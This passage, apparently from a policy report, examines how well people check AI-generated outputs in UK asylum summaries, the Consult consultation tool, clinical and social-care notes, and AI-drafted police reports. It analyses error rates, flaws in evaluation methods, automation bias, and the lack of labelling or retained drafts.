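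They also report that the Home Office confirmed it had not followed the AI Playbook, the government's guidance for departments, and referred to the pilots in its explanation. The pilots came before the Playbook, which dates from February 2025, but the summaries were rolled out more than a year after it.

Applicants were still not told about the tool when it went into use. Open Rights Group's *Automating the hostile environment*, published before the rollout, reported that the Home Office had said it would not inform them. Alsherif and Deen confirmed in June that applicants did not know about the summaries and could not see or correct them. No change had become public by late October.

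The Home Office was still using AI on interview records that month, when Open Rights Group published a longer report, Chiusi (2026), in *Automated Discrimination*. The department replied that trained staff make the decisions, and that it regularly evaluates the tools and plans to publish updated results, according to UA.News' *ORG says AI is being secretly used by the UK Home Office*, which relays a Guardian report. The pilot did not measure the error rate of unscreened summaries or the share of errors that caseworkers caught, so the updated results would need to include both.

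## Sorting public consultation responses in the UK government

The UK government's Consult tool sorts the public's answers to consultations by theme. It produces thousands of small outputs that each take seconds to check, whereas a caseworker needs many minutes to check an asylum summary against a transcript. The Incubator for AI (i.AI), the team in the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) that developed Consult, has also published far more than the Home Office about what people changed in AI outputs. In i.AI's trials, people changed Consult's themes for between 27% and 40% of answers. The trials don't show how many errors people missed, and their main measures would barely change if a rare objection were lost.

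### How Consult works

The government runs about 600 consultations a year, some with more than 100,000 responses. Analysts traditionally read some of the responses, list the themes, then read every response and record which themes it contains.

Consult uses a language model for both jobs, which DSIT named as GPT-4o in a transparency record of May 2025. The model reads the answers to one question in batches and lists the themes in each batch. It then merges duplicates and rewords the themes neutrally. The officials running the consultation revise this list by merging, splitting, adding or renaming themes. Next, the model goes through every answer and assigns it any number of themes from the list, or none. Reviewers can then open an answer and tick or untick themes. In the trials, the software stored the model's themes, the reviewer's themes and the time of each check, so i.AI could count every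 change.

Assigning the wrong theme to an answer affects only that answer, but if a theme is missing from the list, Consult will misfile every answer that makes that point.

### What reviewers changed in Scotland

The first live trial of Consult used a Scottish Government consultation on regulating non-surgical cosmetic procedures, such as Botox injections. It drew responses from 2,075 individuals and 132 organisations, according to the Scottish Government's *Regulation and licensing of non-surgical cosmetic procedures*. *Consult Evaluation* (Makinson, Lowe and colleagues, 2025) reports that four officials revised the themes. Six reviewers then divided up the answers and checked every one. They left the themes Consult had assigned unchanged for 60% of answers, and the median check took 23 seconds.

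The evaluation's main measure is the F1 score, which gives credit for partial matches:

F1 = 2 × themes that both chose ÷ (themes Consult chose + themes the reviewer chose)

If Consult assigns themes A and B and the reviewer chooses A, B and C, the score is 2 × 2 ÷ 5, or 0.8. The average over all answers was 0.76.

Reviewers added themes 1,671 times and removed them 763 times, so in their view Consult more often left a theme out than wrongly included one. It was especially poor at recognising points that the list did not cover, using the label "Other" 47 times when the reviewers used it 793 times. Some of those 793 were reviewers' mistakes, because they had overlooked an existing theme. But when they went back to these answers, they often found that a longer list, from before the model's final merging step, already covered the point. They wished they had trusted the model's original themes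 more and changed them less. They also found revising the list exhausting, partly because they could not edit it afterwards and felt it had to be perfect.

Makinson and colleagues argue that policy depends more on which themes are most common than on exact counts, and that the corrections had a negligible effect on the rankings. But on the question they use as an illustration, the corrections changed the most common theme. Consult put theme A first with 318 answers and theme B second with 277. After the corrections, B had 329 and A had 250. No theme on that question moved more than one place, but on four of the six questions, one theme moved four or five places.

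### Whether Consult is as good as a person

The largest trial used a Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) consultation on disability benefits. The Incubator for AI's *Consult Evaluation* (2025) reports that 125 people checked 87,738 answers. In the first phase, two people separately checked the same 1,000 answers to each of 17 questions. After experts gave more feedback on the themes, single reviewers checked the remaining 70,738 answers.

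The table compares both trials with a third, on a review of the water sector. The water figures come from i.AI's publications list, *Insights*, and the UK government announcement *Ground-breaking use of AI saves taxpayers’ money and delivers greater government efficiency*.

| | Cosmetic procedures | Water | Disability benefits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers where reviewers kept Consult's themes | 60% | 64–69% | 73% |
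| F1 score, Consult and a reviewer | 0.76 | 0.79 and 0.82 | 0.82 |
| Answers where two reviewers chose identical themes | – | 55% | 65% |
| F1 score, two reviewers | – | 0.74 | 0.71 |

The UK government concludes that Consult is at least as accurate as people, because reviewers agreed with it more than with each other. But the reviewers were editing Consult's suggestions, and when two people edit the same draft, their versions usually end up closer to the draft than to each other. If each reviewer independently changes a third of the answers, each agrees with Consult on 67% of them, but both leave the same answer unchanged only 44% of the time. Reviewers would still agree with Consult more than with each other even if every change corrected a real error that the other person had missed.

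The announcement also compares the wrong figures. It says Consult agreed with one or both groups of experts on almost 83% of answers, while the groups agreed with each other on 55%. Consult had two groups it could match and each group had only one, so it is fairer to compare the 55% with the 64–69% in the table.

The two comparisons in the DWP trial come from different phases, and scores can differ widely between phases, as a separate set of answers collected through a campaign website shows. For those answers, Consult's first-phase F1 scores against the two reviewers were about 0.46 and 0.42, slightly below the 0.48 between the reviewers. In the second phase, Consult scored about 0.86. The Incubator for AI calls this encouraging but does not explain the increase. Clearer themes may have helped, or the second group of reviewers may have accepted more of what they saw.

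A fairer test would have people choose themes without seeing Consult's. An early test that DSIT describes seems to have done this. Two policy advisers each labelled 200 answers to three questions, and a senior colleague's labels were treated as correct. In this small test of an early version of the tool, the advisers matched the colleague's themes 70–73% of the time, while Consult matched them 62% of the time.

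### What people checked in the water review

The Independent Water Commission, which reviewed the water industry in England and Wales, asked for evidence between February and April 2025. The UK government says that Consult sorted over 50,000 responses in about two hours for £240, and that experts needed only 22 hours to "check the results". That is about 1.6 seconds per response, too little time to read them all.

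The experts checked a sample. The Independent Water Commission (2025) says an evaluation compared Consult's output with that of human reviewers "across a sample of responses", but does not give the sample's size. The government does not say whether the 22 hours were spent on this evaluation, though that seems likely. The median check in the DWP trial took 19 seconds. At that rate, 22 hours would allow about 4,200 checks, or about 2,100 answers if two people read each one. The sample was probably smaller because long answers pull the average time above the median.

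The figure of "50,000 responses" counts submissions rather than individual answers, and the questionnaire had 73 questions. The Independent Water Commission's *Annex A* (2025) records 14,756 written answers to a single question about who should set priorities. Consult also may not have sorted every submission. About 96% of submissions came through four campaigns, and the Commission handled two of these campaigns, which had 4,146 submissions, outside the main analysis because they did not follow the questionnaire.

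Policy experts read the long submissions that water companies, regulators and charities sent in their own formats in full, and analysed each one individually. Members of the public who filled in the questionnaire had less assurance that anyone would read their answers.

*Insights* dates the evaluation April 15, eight days before the deadline. If that date is right, the sample could not include the last submissions. DWP faced the same problem and had reviewers check another 200 answers per question after its consultation closed. They left 73% unchanged, the same share as before. The Commission does not mention a similar check.

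### How an average hides a rare objection

Suppose 10,000 people comment on a plan to hold all benefit assessments in person, and 40 of them point out that people on ventilators at home cannot travel. The list of themes has no entry for this, so Consult files all 40 responses under the cost of travel. Even if it scores 0 on those responses and 1 on all the others, its average F1 score is a near-perfect 0.996, but officials never learn that the plan needs an exemption.

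A ranking of themes would not reveal the problem either. In the DWP trial, the Incubator for AI's ranking test excluded any theme that appeared in fewer than 5% of answers, which would be 500 answers here. The Incubator argues that small changes in count can move rare themes many places in the ranking, and that these themes matter less to the overall picture. This is reasonable if officials want to know what most respondents think, but they also consult to learn about problems they had not thought of, which a single respondent can point out.

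Something similar happened on a small scale in Scotland. On the question whose top two themes swapped places, reviewers found the rarest theme in ten answers, and Consult found it in only five of those. By comparison, Consult missed 16 of the 250 answers in which reviewers found theme A. The rarest theme stayed in tenth place, so the ranking measure did not reflect the five missed answers. Ten answers are too few to establish that Consult is generally worse at finding rare themes.

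DWP's reviewers could mark an answer "None of the above" if it made a relevant point that the themes did not cover. They did so for 4.5% of answers in the second phase, or about 3,200. The Incubator for AI reasonably takes this low figure as reassurance that the list had missed no common theme. Officials should also look for unexpected objections in those 3,200 answers. Consult could not apply this label, so any such answers that nobody reviewed would go unmarked.

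Counting themes also rewards organised campaigns. In *Governments Are Using AI To Draft Legislation. What Could Possibly Go Wrong?* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), Chris Schmitz, a researcher at the Hertie School in Berlin, warns that AI makes it easier to flood consultations. As people generate more submissions with AI, a theme's frequency becomes a less reliable measure of how many people hold a view.

### Where to spend limited checking time

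A department with 50,000 answers and 22 hours for checking could review 3,960 of them, or about 8%, at 20 seconds each. At the DWP trial's rate of 27%, 13,500 of the 50,000 answers would need a change.

As with re-marking exam answers, checking a random sample would measure the errors well but correct only about 1,070 of the 13,500. A small sample can also miss a rare objection altogether. In the earlier example, a random sample of 200 of the 10,000 answers would have a 45% chance of including none of the 40 about ventilators.

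Reviewers could instead check the answers whose themes are least certain, which the department might find by running the sorting several times and picking the answers whose themes change. But many of these answers will be ambiguous enough that two people would also disagree about them, so reviewers would spend time replacing one defensible theme with another. They would also miss the ventilator answers if the model filed them under travel costs every time.

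A third option is to use past corrections to predict which answers need an edit. On the Scottish question discussed above, reviewers removed theme A from 84 of the 318 answers to which Consult had assigned it (26%). For all other themes, they removed 64 of 642 assignments (10%). Someone who noticed this early could have checked theme A first. But even if prediction were perfect and every one of the 3,960 checks found an answer that needed changing, about 9,500 others would still go uncorrected.

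#### The Edit Discovery method

Mirrokni, Kiyani and colleagues (2026), in *Edit Discovery in Human–AI Interactions*, turn this kind of prediction into an algorithm called EDIT. They want to collect corrections that can improve AI systems, but a public body could use the same method to allocate reviewers' time. The reviewer, whom they call the editor, may be a person or a stronger AI system. EDIT tries to minimise the share of unchecked items that needed an edit, while limiting both the cost of checking and the share of checks that find nothing to change. It sends an item to the editor if:

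p > α + β × c

Here p is the estimated probability that the editor would change the item, and c is the cost of checking it. The threshold α applies to every item, and β makes expensive items harder to select. If α is 0.3 and β is 0.01 per second, an answer that takes 10 seconds to check needs a probability above 0.4, and one that takes 40 seconds needs a probability above 0.7. Mirrokni and colleagues prove that the best possible rule has this form if the true probabilities are known. In practice, EDIT has to learn them as follows:

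1. A batch of items arrives, and a scoring program estimates p for each.
2. EDIT sets β just high enough to keep the selected items within the budget.
3. The editor checks those items and changes or confirms each one.
4. If the editor confirmed more than the target share, EDIT raises α and becomes more selective. If the editor confirmed less, it lowers α.
5. If the scoring program can learn, it updates its estimates from the results, and the next batch arrives.

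Suppose the target is 50% and the editor confirms four of five items, or 80%. With a step size of 0.1, α rises by 0.1 × (0.8 − 0.5), or 0.03. Over many batches, these adjustments keep the average share of confirmed items near or below the target, whatever items arrive.

Mirrokni and colleagues tested EDIT on answers by Meta's Llama-3.3-70B to questions from four sets covering mathematics, science and general knowledge. Each test had 250 batches of ten answers, and the editor could check up to five per batch. They compared three ways of estimating p: random numbers, a language model's own estimate, and a small program that learned from earlier edits. They also had a language model directly choose which answers to check. On all four sets, the program that learned from edits left the lowest share of needed edits among the unchecked answers.

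The test conditions were easier than those of a consultation. The editor could check half of the answers, compared with 8% in the example above. Mirrokni and colleagues judged whether an answer needed an edit mainly by the question sets' official answers, supplemented by a person and an AI model auditing 200 items, but consultation themes rarely have one right answer. The tests also drew items repeatedly from a fixed pool, so the learning program may have benefited from seeing the same answers again. One set has only 500 problems, so 2,500 draws would use each about five times on average.

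The mathematical guarantee covers unnecessary checks and the budget but not missed errors, so a department would still need some random checks. EDIT also counts every edit equally and learns from edits that people have already made. It might therefore send reviewers many answers where the AI confused two familiar themes and none of the ventilator answers. If a random check finds a ventilator answer, a reviewer can search all 10,000 answers for "ventilator" in a few minutes and find most of the others.

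### The case for Consult

Manual analysis has faults too. In the early test, the two advisers agreed with each other on only 62% of themes. According to DSIT, they also made procedural errors on 29 of 1,200 responses, such as skipping an answer or putting a label in the wrong place. People make more of these errors when they are tired, and a large consultation can take months to read. Consult did the same work in three minutes instead of six hours. It also draws its themes from all the answers, whereas analysts usually start from a subset that may miss a rare objection.

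The DWP trial found no sign that Consult served disabled people worse. Reviewers changed its themes for 27.0% of answers from people who reported a disability or health condition and 27.6% of answers from those who did not.

Officials could use the time that Consult saves to read more responses. At the median speeds in the trials, one person could check 50,000 answers in seven to nine weeks, though long answers would make it take somewhat longer in practice. A department could spare that time for an important decision. When DSIT used the software on 800 responses about digital inclusion, officials identified the main themes faster but still had to read every response to write the report, according to *Insights*.

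Officials would not necessarily read that much every time. In May 2025 the UK government promised that officials would always use a dashboard to review the themes and how Consult had sorted the responses, either by reading answers or by looking at charts. Ruth Fox, director of the Hansard Society, which studies Parliament, told Stokel-Walker that people still need to check whether the themes are accurate, and that officials should disclose when they use AI.

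DSIT says civil servants must check Consult's output before they use it in a report. It offers no appeals process for the tool, because Consult makes no decisions, and leaves complaints about responses to each department. Someone whose objection Consult misfiled would probably not know to complain. In May 2025, DSIT acknowledged that it was still working through legal concerns about whether officials would properly read and consider every response. Departments have since used Consult in 38 live consultations, according to the Government Digital Service, which plans to offer it to all central departments from 2027, subject to further testing.

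## Clinical and social care notes

Doctors and social workers now use software that records a consultation or home visit and drafts the note. These notes are in one way easier to check than asylum summaries, because the checker was usually in the room. But in the experiment closest to this work, doctors missed most of the errors that researchers had planted in AI drafts. At the US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), which runs hospitals and clinics for military veterans, inspectors found no way to tell which patient records AI had helped to write.

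### From a recording to a decision

In most of these tools, speech recognition turns the recording into text and the software labels who said what. A language model then summarises the transcript, usually under the headings of a standard form. *What do the public think about artificial intelligence note-taking tools* (Meers, Leishman and Salter, 2026) reports that dozens of English councils are piloting such tools for social care assessments and other meetings.

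Each stage can introduce errors. If a daughter says she can no longer manage the stairs and the transcription software attributes this to her mother, the note records a need that the mother may not have. The language model may omit that a patient has stopped taking a medicine, or add an examination that the doctor never carried out. Comparing the note with the transcript would reveal the last two errors but not the misattribution, because the transcript contains it too. As with No More Marking's misread handwriting, the reviewer has to go back to the original, in this case the recording or their own memory.

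A doctor who has never met the patient may choose a treatment based on an AI-drafted note, and a council may use an AI-drafted assessment to decide how much care to provide. Clinicians can also produce a note without a recording, by giving a general chatbot clinical information and asking it to write one. The VA Office of Inspector General's *Review of VHA's Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warned in January that staff can use the output of such tools to support medical decisions and can copy it elsewhere. If a second clinician copies a false sentence into her own note, a third may take the two notes as independent evidence that it is true.

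### How much clinicians change

The physicians in *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* left about one note in seven unchanged, but that figure doesn't show how many errors the drafts contained.

The VA Office of Inspector General's *Review of Generative Artificial Intelligence Chat Tools for Clinical Use* (2026) cites a study by Asgari and colleagues (2025) in which 1.5% of a model's output was invented. Of these inventions, 44% were major, meaning that they could have affected diagnosis or treatment if left uncorrected. The model also left out 3.5% of the sentences with relevant clinical information, and 17% of those omissions were major.

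These per-sentence rates add up over a whole note. If 1.5% of sentences are invented, a 30-sentence note will contain 0.45 invented sentences on average, and about one note in five will contain a major invention. Major omissions are about as common per sentence (0.6%, against 0.7% for major inventions), but there may be more of them per note because a conversation usually has more relevant sentences than the note that summarises it. The rates also depend on the instructions given to the model, so another clinic could get quite different results with the same software.

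*A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* covers 35 studies, from 2023 to 2025, of AI drafts of doctors' replies to messages patients send through a clinic's website. In real clinics, staff used few of the drafts and nearly always needed to edit those they used. The drafts were generally longer than clinicians' own replies. Measured time savings were inconsistent, although many clinicians felt the drafts reduced their workload.

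When researchers have found that AI drafts save time, the saving can be small. A New York University study found that drafts cut response times by 7%, or about 20 seconds per reply, according to TechTarget's *AI-drafted patient portal messages save 7% on response times*. This implies that a reply normally took nearly five minutes. The researchers thought that reviewing and editing the drafts might offset the saving in the long run.

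In a larger study, Dartmouth researchers compared AI replies with doctors' own replies in 146,000 conversations with patients. Shryock's *AI can sound like a doctor. It can't always think like one* reports that the AI replies often ran too long, left out follow-up questions and included irrelevant or inaccurate medical details. Its summary says the drafts often create more editing work than they save. But the researchers estimated the editing from the differences between the replies and did not time doctors editing, and a doctor might accept a reply she would have written differently. Patient Care's *AI Drafts for Patient Portal Replies* (2026) is closer to the evidence in saying that the drafts could add editing work in some cases.

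These message figures can't be used as an edit rate for notes. To draft a reply, the model has to predict what the doctor would advise, while a note mostly records what people have already said. Clinicians should have less to change in a note, but they may also check it less closely because the patient won't be reading it right away.

### Social workers' transcription tools in the UK

The main UK evidence on care notes comes from the Ada Lovelace Institute, a data and AI research body, which published its findings in February 2026. It interviewed 39 social workers and managers at 17 local authorities in England and Scotland between spring and autumn 2025, according to CASCAIDr (2026), which advises people on their rights to adult social care. The institute counted 85 local authorities using AI transcription for social care, according to CARE (2026), a Christian charity. A single platform,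 Accurx, gave 98% of family doctors access to AI transcription, but this figure doesn't measure how many used it.

The errors ranged from "gibberish" to false details, including mistaken warnings that a person had suicidal thoughts. Gibberish is less dangerous because any reader can spot it, whereas a false warning of suicide risk reads like a normal entry in a care record. It could lead a council to intervene in a family's life, or affect how the next social worker treats the person. If the software left out a real warning, that could be even worse and harder to notice.

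Interviews can establish that such errors happen, but not how often they happen or how many go unnoticed.

#### The time a proper check takes

*Call for stronger governance of AI transcription in social work* (Eichler, 2026) reports that many of the social workers said the tools saved them time. How much time they save depends on how they check the draft. Suppose a home visit lasts an hour and people speak at 150 words a minute. The transcript will have 9,000 words, which takes about 38 minutes to read at 240 words a minute. Listening to the recording again takes an hour, while reading only an 800-word draft takes between three and four minutes.

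If the tool saves a social worker 40 minutes of writing, reading the whole transcript uses up nearly all of that time. Reading only the draft keeps most of the saving, but then the check depends on her memory. That may work well the same afternoon, but it will work less well if she checks the draft of a Monday visit on Friday, after seeing a dozen other families.

Like asylum applicants, the people the social worker visited could check the draft if the council sent it to them. Some would dispute her judgement as well as the facts, so she would have to keep the two kinds of correction separate.

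#### Who social workers think is responsible

The institute found that social workers assume full responsibility for the tools but vary widely in their views of the tools' accuracy and of what a "human in the loop" means, according to the passage quoted in the Probation Institute's *Scribe and Prejudice*. They therefore don't agree on how much checking a note needs. Before signing, one social worker may compare every line with the transcript while another skims the draft.

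Social workers could face "professional or legal repercussions" for inaccurate notes, according to Professional Social Work's article on the study, *Social workers at risk of legal action over AI inaccuracies*. Holding a social worker responsible for a false statement is reasonable if she had time to read the draft and could have spotted the error, but much less so if her council bought the tool, never measured its errors and raised her caseload because of the time it was supposed to save. Eichler reports that assessments of the tools prioritised efficiency over outcomes for people, but a council that measures only time saved cannot tell its staff how many errors to expect.

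Parker (2026), writing for the institute in *Scribe and prejudice*, says the tools could let social workers spend considerably more time with the people in their care, provided there is robust regulation, testing and guidance. The institute does not argue for giving the tools up. More time with people could also improve the records, since a social worker who isn't typing during a visit may notice things that never appear in a transcript, such as an empty fridge.

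### Experiments with planted errors

In a 2025 study in npj Digital Medicine, Biro and colleagues planted errors in AI drafts to measure how often doctors caught them. PC Med Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* summarises the study's design. Twenty primary care physicians from 13 clinical sites of a hospital system in the Baltimore–Washington area each read 18 patient messages with AI-drafted replies, four of which contained errors, and edited the replies before "sending" them in a simulation. The researchers then checked whether the edits had removed the errors.

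On average, the physicians missed about two-thirds of the errors, and only one of the 20 dealt with all four. Depending on the draft, between 35% and 45% of the physicians sent a faulty reply without changing anything. This implies that in roughly another quarter of cases they edited the reply but left the error in. An office that treated any edit as a sign of careful review would have counted those replies as checked.

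The study is small. Each physician had four errors to catch, so an individual catch rate could only be 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100%. No patients were waiting for the replies, which may have made the physicians less careful than usual.

The review *Augmentation or erosion* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues that shows how much a wrong suggestion can sway even an expert. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms on a standard scale of suspicion for cancer, and each image came with a suggested rating that they believed an AI system had produced. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

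| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

When the suggestion was wrong, experience more than doubled the share of correct ratings, but the most experienced radiologists still got more than half of those images wrong. The drop from the first column to the second overstates the harm of a wrong suggestion, because a correct suggestion probably also helped. Isolating that harm would require a comparison with radiologists who saw no suggestion.

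The review adds that fluent language might worsen automation bias in generative tools, but that none of the studies it identified had tested this directly. Other experiments suggest that the bias also depends on the person. PsyPost's *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender, study finds* reports that, in puzzle studies, people who trusted technology more were more likely to accept an AI assistant's faulty suggestions, while people who enjoy hard thinking rejected them more often. When the researchers gave half of 485 participants only 30 seconds per puzzle, accuracy generally fell, but reliance on the assistant remained strong.

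#### Reliance that builds up over time

The ten correct suggestions at the start of the mammogram experiment gave the radiologists a reason to trust the tool, as the screened summaries did for caseworkers in the asylum pilot. The psychologist Nicolas Spatola has studied how a tool's design affects this kind of trust. *The efficiency-accountability tradeoff in AI integration* (Spatola, 2024) compared three kinds of chatbot help: instructions for doing a task, the answer alone, or both.

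In *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, a later summary of his research, Spatola (2026) says that people came to rely more on tools that gave direct answers, and that this reliance made them worse at detecting even obvious errors when the tools were wrong. The summary doesn't give the size of the effect, so it is a reason for caution but can't be used to predict how many errors people will miss.

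A finished care note is a direct answer in this sense. Software that gave the equivalent of instructions would list the topics the social worker still has to cover, or show her the relevant passages of the transcript and leave the writing to her. This would save less time, which is why Spatola treats efficiency and accountability as partly in conflict. He recommends that public bodies test whether staff can still detect failures after repeated use of a tool. A single test during training would miss the effect he describes.

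#### What carries over to official assessment

The mammogram experiment is closest to exam marking, because a radiologist who sees a suggested rating is in much the same position as an examiner who sees an AI mark. It supports hiding the AI mark until the examiner has given her own. The experiment with patient messages is closer to care notes and asylum summaries, where a reviewer has to find one wrong statement in a page of otherwise accurate text.

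The catch rates themselves should not be carried over to real reviews. Planted errors were common in both experiments (22% of the messages and 30% of the later mammograms), and people tend to miss more of what they rarely see. Real reviewers also get tired and have targets to meet. But they sign their names to documents that affect real people, and a social worker reviewing a draft about her own visit can check it against her memory, which the physicians in the simulation could not do. Some of these differences tend to lower catch rates and others to raise them, and nobody knows which effect is stronger.

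The experiments do rule out the assumption that a qualified professional who reads a draft will catch nearly every error in it. A council could run the same kind of test by planting errors in drafts of invented visits and measuring the share its own staff catch. If it used real cases, it would have to make sure it removed every planted error afterwards.

### Chat tools at the US Department of Veterans Affairs

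The VA approved two general chat tools for use with patient information, Microsoft 365 Copilot Chat and its own VA GPT. It was also piloting Ambient AI Scribe, which listens to a clinic visit and drafts the note. In June 2026 the VA Office of Inspector General, the department's independent watchdog, reported that staff were using the chat tools for much the same work as Ambient AI Scribe, but without the scribe's safeguards.

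The department could not count how many staff used the chat tools in clinical work, so the inspectors looked at 135 prompts (instructions to the tools) that staff had shared with one another. Of these, 79 were clinical: 56 for writing notes, 17 for summarising and six for other purposes. Nobody at the department vetted the shared prompts or evaluated what they produced.

The VA classed the scribe as "high-impact" under federal rules, which cover AI that serves as a principal basis for decisions with a significant effect on areas such as health and safety. This classification required testing before use, an impact assessment, continued monitoring, staff training and additional human oversight. The VA did not class the chat tools as high-impact. Its AI leaders compared them to search engines and stressed each user's responsibility. The inspectors rejected the comparison because a chat tool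 writes new text, such as an entry for a patient's record, rather than finding existing pages.

The leaders had some support for their position. The same federal memo that requires safeguards also tells agencies to remove unnecessary bureaucracy, and one leader took this to mean pushing risk management "down to the lowest reasonable level". But a clinician can check only her own notes, so she can't see that a popular prompt is producing the same omission in notes across the country.

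#### Why unlabelled records can't be corrected later

According to the VA Office of Inspector General, the VA has no means of identifying records created with AI. A finished note looks the same whether a doctor typed it or pasted it from a chat tool. If the VA learned that a shared prompt tended to drop drug allergies from patient summaries, it could fix the prompt, but it couldn't identify the summaries already written with it and check them against the original information. The faulty summaries would remain in the records until someone happened to notice a missing allergy, possibly after a patient had reacted to a drug.

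Without labels, the VA also doesn't know how many AI-made notes there are, so it can't calculate their error rate or compare them with notes that people wrote unaided. Labels alone wouldn't show whether the model dropped the allergy or the doctor deleted it. Investigators would also need the original draft, which some laws now require police to keep for AI-drafted reports.

The department's system for reporting medical errors and near misses receives about 180,000 reports a year. The inspectors searched it for mentions of AI and found none. This is weak evidence that the tools are safe. The AI lead at the VA's patient safety centre said that a manager might file a report under what happened to the patient and not identify the tool's role. The inspectors don't describe any patient harmed by a chat tool, but they would have had trouble finding one in these records.

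After the inspectors' first warning in January, the patient safety centre planned to add an AI category to the reporting system. The category will help when the person making the report knows AI was involved, but a nurse who finds a wrong dose in a colleague's six-month-old note usually won't know. The department also promised guidance by April 2027 on the clinical use of chat tools, with quality checks, "transparency mechanisms" and penalties for misuse. Unless those mechanisms include a label on every AI-made note, the main fault the inspectors found will remain.

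#### The inspectors' own use of AI

The inspectors themselves used Copilot Chat to review interview transcripts, documents, questionnaire responses and physical observations for the report. In September, *VA watchdog uses AI to help compile healthcare facility audits* (Graham, 2026) drew attention to the office's use of the tool for inspection data.

The team's safeguards were stronger than those it found among clinicians. Colleagues reviewed and evaluated the prompts beforehand. The team confirmed that the output was faithful to the source material, edited the report and took full responsibility for it. It cited only original sources, never the AI's text, and disclosed its use of AI in an appendix. A reader who doubts a finding can therefore ask for the evidence behind it.

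The appendix does not say how many outputs the team checked, how long this took or what errors it found. Checking that an output is faithful to its source mainly tests what the output contains, so it can also miss omissions. If Copilot had left a telling remark out of an interview summary, every sentence in the summary could still have passed the check. To notice the omission, the inspectors would have had to remember the remark or find it in the transcript.

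The office says its own use of AI is not high-impact because its teams do not treat AI as the principal basis for decisions. A VA doctor who edits a drafted note before signing it could make the same claim. Both claims depend on how closely people read the sources, and neither the department nor its inspectors have published a measurement of that.

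## Police reports drafted from body camera recordings

California now requires police departments to label reports that AI helped to write and to keep the AI's first draft. The VA has no such label for its patient records. When legislators were debating California's rule, the most popular tool for writing these reports could not comply with it. Axon, which makes Tasers and police body cameras, had designed the tool, Draft One, not to store the first draft. Without that draft, a court that finds a false detail in a report can't tell whether the model or the officer wrote it.

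### From a recording to a signature

Draft One transcribes the audio from an officer's body camera, and an OpenAI language model turns the transcript into the report's narrative, which describes what happened. Draft One does not use the video, so if a driver throws a bag out of the window and nobody mentions it, the draft will leave it out. Officers therefore have a reason to describe events aloud as they happen.

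The officer chooses the type of incident and receives a draft with gaps in square brackets, where she is supposed to add what the recording lacks, but she can also just delete the brackets. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group that investigated the tool in 2025, says she then signs an acknowledgement and pastes the text into the department's report. In the version that the Palm Beach County Sheriff's Office in Florida uses, she declares that she has reviewed the report and made any necessary edits, that it matches her recollection, and that she is willing to testify to its accuracy.

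Departments can switch on further safeguards. During a trial of the tool, police in Warren, Michigan, had to write at least 10% of each narrative themselves, according to WXYZ's *Michigan officers turn to AI for police reports*. An officer could write the required 40 words of a 400-word narrative by filling gaps or rewording a few sentences, without checking the rest.

Draft One can also plant errors for officers to find and delete. In a demonstration that WXYZ watched, the draft included a claim that a suspect had an alibi involving a time loop. Deleting the claim shows that an officer looked at that sentence, but she could spot it while skimming and still miss a wrong name. Axon told police in Frederick, Colorado, that on at least three occasions a bug had let officers bypass the safeguards against submitting unread reports.

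### Why a single sentence matters

Prosecutors use police reports to decide whether to charge someone, and judges use them to decide whether to release a defendant before trial. *SB 524* (2025), the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of the bill that became the new law, questions whether AI-written reports are reliable enough for either decision. A defendant could spend weeks in jail because of a false statement in a report before any court compares it with the recording.

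At trial, the officer has to answer for the report. Police1's *AI can write the police report. But who defends it in court?* (2026) covers an October 2026 talk to police leaders by Eric Atstupenas, a lawyer for the Massachusetts Chiefs of Police Association. He said a department should be able to prove how a report came about, who wrote it, and whether anyone reviewed it. He also warned that officers may check their first few drafts carefully and then relax after dozens of accurate ones, the same gradual growth in reliance that Spatola describes.

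Atstupenas cited a Chicago case in which federal judge Sara Ellis questioned the credibility of immigration agents. At least one agent had used ChatGPT to help prepare a use-of-force report, and Ellis also found discrepancies between official accounts and video. The case set no binding rule on AI reports, and an appeals court later vacated her injunction because the dispute had become moot.

### The errors that officers caught

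*AI is writing police reports, but studies find it doesn't save time* (Fradella and White, 2026) describes an error found in Australia when Draft One was tested on a past case, which ABC News reported in October 2026. The draft stated that a person with a hidden firearm had previously threatened a woman's life, but according to the officer who reviewed the footage, she had said there were no threats. Such an error could have changed a case, and a reader would have had no reason to doubt it because it fitted the other facts.

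A better-known error did no harm because it was absurd. In Heber City, Utah, the camera picked up the Disney film *The Princess and the Frog* playing in the background, so the draft stated that an officer had turned into a frog. Sims reports in *That time when an AI police report hallucinated an officer* that the officer editing the report caught the error before submission.

The frog also shows that a draft can be wrong even when it is based on the recording, since the film was heard too. A model can likewise attribute a recorded line to the wrong person or treat a joke as a confession. This weakens a common defence of these tools, made by Jason Lucas, an Oklahoma City detective whom the Assembly committee quotes as saying that everything in an AI-generated report "was heard".

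No department can work out its officers' catch rate from cases like these, or from its own files if the drafts no longer exist.

### What Draft One stores

The EFF read Axon's manuals along with emails, contracts and police reports obtained through public records requests. It found that Draft One kept neither the first AI draft nor any later version. The draft disappeared once the officer pasted the text into the report and closed the window, so nobody could later compare multiple drafts generated from the same recording. The EFF wants police to stop using AI for reports, but Axon's own staff also say that the product does not keep drafts.

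Draft One's usage log recorded when an officer requested a draft, when the officer signed the acknowledgement, and when somebody changed the settings, according to the EFF's guide to requesting these records. The log did not record edits to the text. Administrators could look up one officer or one piece of evidence, but could not list all the AI-drafted reports in their department.

Departments could generally find those reports only if they had labelled them. The sheriff's office in Palm Beach County searched for the words "Draft One" in its standard disclosure and found more than 3,000 reports from about four months. Police in Lafayette, Indiana, did not require a disclosure and told the EFF that they could not make such a list. Axon tracked the reports internally, so it could list them, and it exported the data for the Frederick police when they asked.

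#### Axon's reasons for not keeping drafts

At a public discussion, an Axon product manager said the company did not store the original AI draft because it did not want to "create more disclosure headaches" for police and prosecutors. Axon also argues that Draft One follows normal practice. It told Ars Technica, for *Cops’ favorite AI tool automatically deletes evidence of when AI was used*, that police have long saved only the final, approved report, and that officers remain fully responsible for its content. Another Axon employee compared the AI draft to the drafts officers write in a word processor, which nobody expects them to keep.

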